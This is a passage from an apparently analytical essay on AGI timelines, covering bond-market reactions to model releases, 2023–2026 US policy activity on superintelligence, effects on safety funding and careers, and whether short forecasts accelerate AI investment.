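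Yields fell, although the simple argument predicts that news of faster progress would raise them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and it usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds, they estimated that chance alone would produce changes this large about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

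They then split the releases by whether the median forecast on the harder of the two Metaculus AGI questions moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell clearly only around releases where the forecast moved earlier, and the corrected probability of a chance result was below 1% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The result did not depend on any single release and held after they accounted for economic surprises and other news. Bond investors therefore seem to respond to some of the same events as AGI forecasters.

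It is much less clear what those investors believe. Taken at face value, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Neither is a natural response to surprisingly fast AI progress, so economists have suggested other explanations:

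- **Unequal gains.** Owners of shares may gain from AI while people who rely on safe bonds lose income. In Caleb Maresca's model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- **More saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy households richer. They save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down.
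- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would help the US government repay what it owes. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth.

Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which is some evidence against the third explanation. The first two depend partly on rising share prices, but neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chip designer Nvidia rose unusually around the releases. Investors might have expected the gains to come later or to go to companies outside the stock market, but the lack of an unusual rise still counts somewhat against both explanations.

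The result also depends on which models are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after releases of models that anyone could download. Theory can also predict either a rise or a fall in rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Until economists know which way rates should move, low rates are weak evidence that investors expect AGI to come late, and falling rates are weak evidence that they expect it soon.

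### Timelines in Washington

One of the two best-known open letters of 2023 called for the six-month pause that Bengio supported. The other, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither letter depended on a date for AGI, but that July Bengio told senators that human-level AI might be only a few years away.

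By 2025, AI companies were using short timelines to ask for government help. In March, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge by late 2026 or 2027, and in the same document asked for tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for AI. Short timelines can therefore be used to argue for building faster as well as for slowing down.

In June 2025, members of a House committee on competition with China discussed AGI as something they might soon have to deal with. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, such a discussion would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

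Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This shows how far the forecast had spread, but not that it changed any decision. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors followed *AI 2027* with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. They wanted governments to slow research, make AI companies more open about their work, and spread power among more companies and countries.

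Congress paid more attention that September. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also arranged for Hinton, Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark to brief senators privately, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management, as AI Futures Project announced.

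There were other reasons for this activity besides timelines. Semafor linked Sanders's plans to recent AI security incidents, which would have worried senators regardless of their views on AGI. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with two colleagues, a Democrat and a Republican, on a separate bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The case for that bill does not depend on when AGI arrives, because a model could help someone make a weapon long before it could do every job.

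The AI Futures Project's argument in November depended directly on a timeline forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote that pausing or slowing the development of the most advanced models was incredibly urgent if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was coming in 2027. They thought companies were not on track to make an SAR safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Congress could wait for better evidence if an SAR were ten years away, but a law that takes two years to pass would be too late for one arriving in a year.

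### Research, grants and careers

Timelines have affected the AI safety field more directly, because people there often choose projects based on how much time they think is left. In early 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people prepare for AGI, and gave the possibility of AGI by 2030 as one of its main reasons. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but the shorter timelines led it to put other causes aside.

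The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of its history researching the mathematics of safe AI. In early 2024, it moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it no longer expected that research to succeed in time. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement, listed by Wiblin, that calls for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

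Grant-makers face a similar choice, and some have reportedly turned down slow projects because they expected AGI to arrive first. A simple calculation shows why a new forecast can have such a large effect. Suppose a funder gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years and can pay for one of two things:

- A one-year research project. It is worth 3 units if AGI comes within five years, because few other people will have had time to work on the problem, and 1 unit if AGI comes later.
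- Training for new researchers. It is worth nothing if AGI comes within five years, because they will not be ready.

Suppose a project is worth 3 units if AGI comes early and 1 unit if it comes later, while training is worth something only if AGI comes later. If the chance of early AGI is 30%, the project's expected value is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6 units. To match it, the training must be worth at least 1.6 / 0.7, or about 2.3 units, if AGI comes later. If the chance of early AGI rises to 60%, the project's expected value rises to 2.2 units and the training must be worth at least 5.5. Many slow projects that were worth funding at 30% would not be worth funding at 60%.

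The same calculation supports keeping some slow projects. Even after its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project thought AGI might well arrive in 2028 or later. If every funder moved to one-year projects, nobody would be training the researchers or building the institutions needed in that case, and an extra dollar spent on slow projects could do more good than one spent on another quick project.

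People who plan for early AGI can answer that they will be able to change course if it doesn't arrive, while those who plan for late AGI would not have time to if it came early. That is a good reason to do urgent work first, but not to do only urgent work, because a five-year training programme that starts in 2031 will produce no graduates before 2036.

The reversals in forecasts are another reason for caution. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025, then much earlier in 2026. Someone who changed careers after each update would have started over several times in less than two years. People's circumstances also differ. An experienced engineer at an AI company may be most useful in the next twelve months, while a first-year student would give up much more by leaving university.

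### Can short forecasts bring AGI closer?

Short forecasts might be partly self-fulfilling. If investors expect AGI soon, they may pay for more computing power, which speeds up progress and shortens forecasts further, though the effect weakens at each step.

Extra spending does not always buy extra computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the seven months after December 2025, although computing had become about 30% cheaper each year over the previous decade. He attributed the rise to demand for chips growing faster than supply, since manufacturers were increasing their stock of chip-printing machines by only about 20% a year.

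Even when the money does buy chips, the effect on dates may be small. Suppose that half of Meta's 2026 spending, about $70 billion, depends on hopes of early superintelligence. That is about a tenth more than the four companies would otherwise spend. If it gives AI developers a tenth more computing power, and the world's total triples every year, as Wiblin says, they reach any given level about a month sooner:

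12 × ln(1.1) / ln(3) ≈ 1 month

Suppose that investors spent this extra money because forecasters had shortened their timelines by a year. Forecasters see the faster progress and move their dates another month earlier, which attracts a twelfth as much money as the first shift did, and so on. The total shift is 12 / (1 − 1/12), or about 13 months instead of 12. Timelines would keep shortening without limit only if each month of shortening attracted enough money to bring AGI at least a month closer. Forecasters who had already allowed for rising budgets, as Cotra did, should not shorten their timelines again when the money arrives.

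Spending did not slow when forecasts lengthened in 2025, as it should have if the effect were strong. In October of that year, Meta raised the lower end of its 2025 spending plan from $66 billion to $70 billion and said that its spending would grow by notably more in 2026 than in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the four companies were spending 84% more than a year earlier. This is not conclusive, because their leaders may have private forecasts that never lengthened. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a company changed its budget because of a new AGI date, or a comparison of companies with similar orders but different expectations.

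Money could also reach AI companies without anyone deciding that AGI is near. In Caballero's model, wealthy people's savings lower interest rates, which helps support high share prices and further AI investment. Andrews and Farboodi found that corporate bond yields also fell around the releases that shortened the Metaculus forecast. But a fall of 0.1 percentage points saves only $100 million a year on $100 billion of debt, a tiny amount compared with these companies' budgets.

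Investors can also lose patience. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October 2026 after its profits and revenue missed expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Both companies can borrow, but they cannot increase spending at this pace indefinitely unless revenue catches up.

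Short forecasts can also delay AGI by persuading governments to regulate or pause AI development. A year-long pause would probably have a much larger effect than the extra month in the Meta example, though it might delay AGI by less than a year, because companies that kept buying chips throughout the pause could resume with about three times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments acted on the project's warning and no SAR arrived in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had been too early or the pause had worked.
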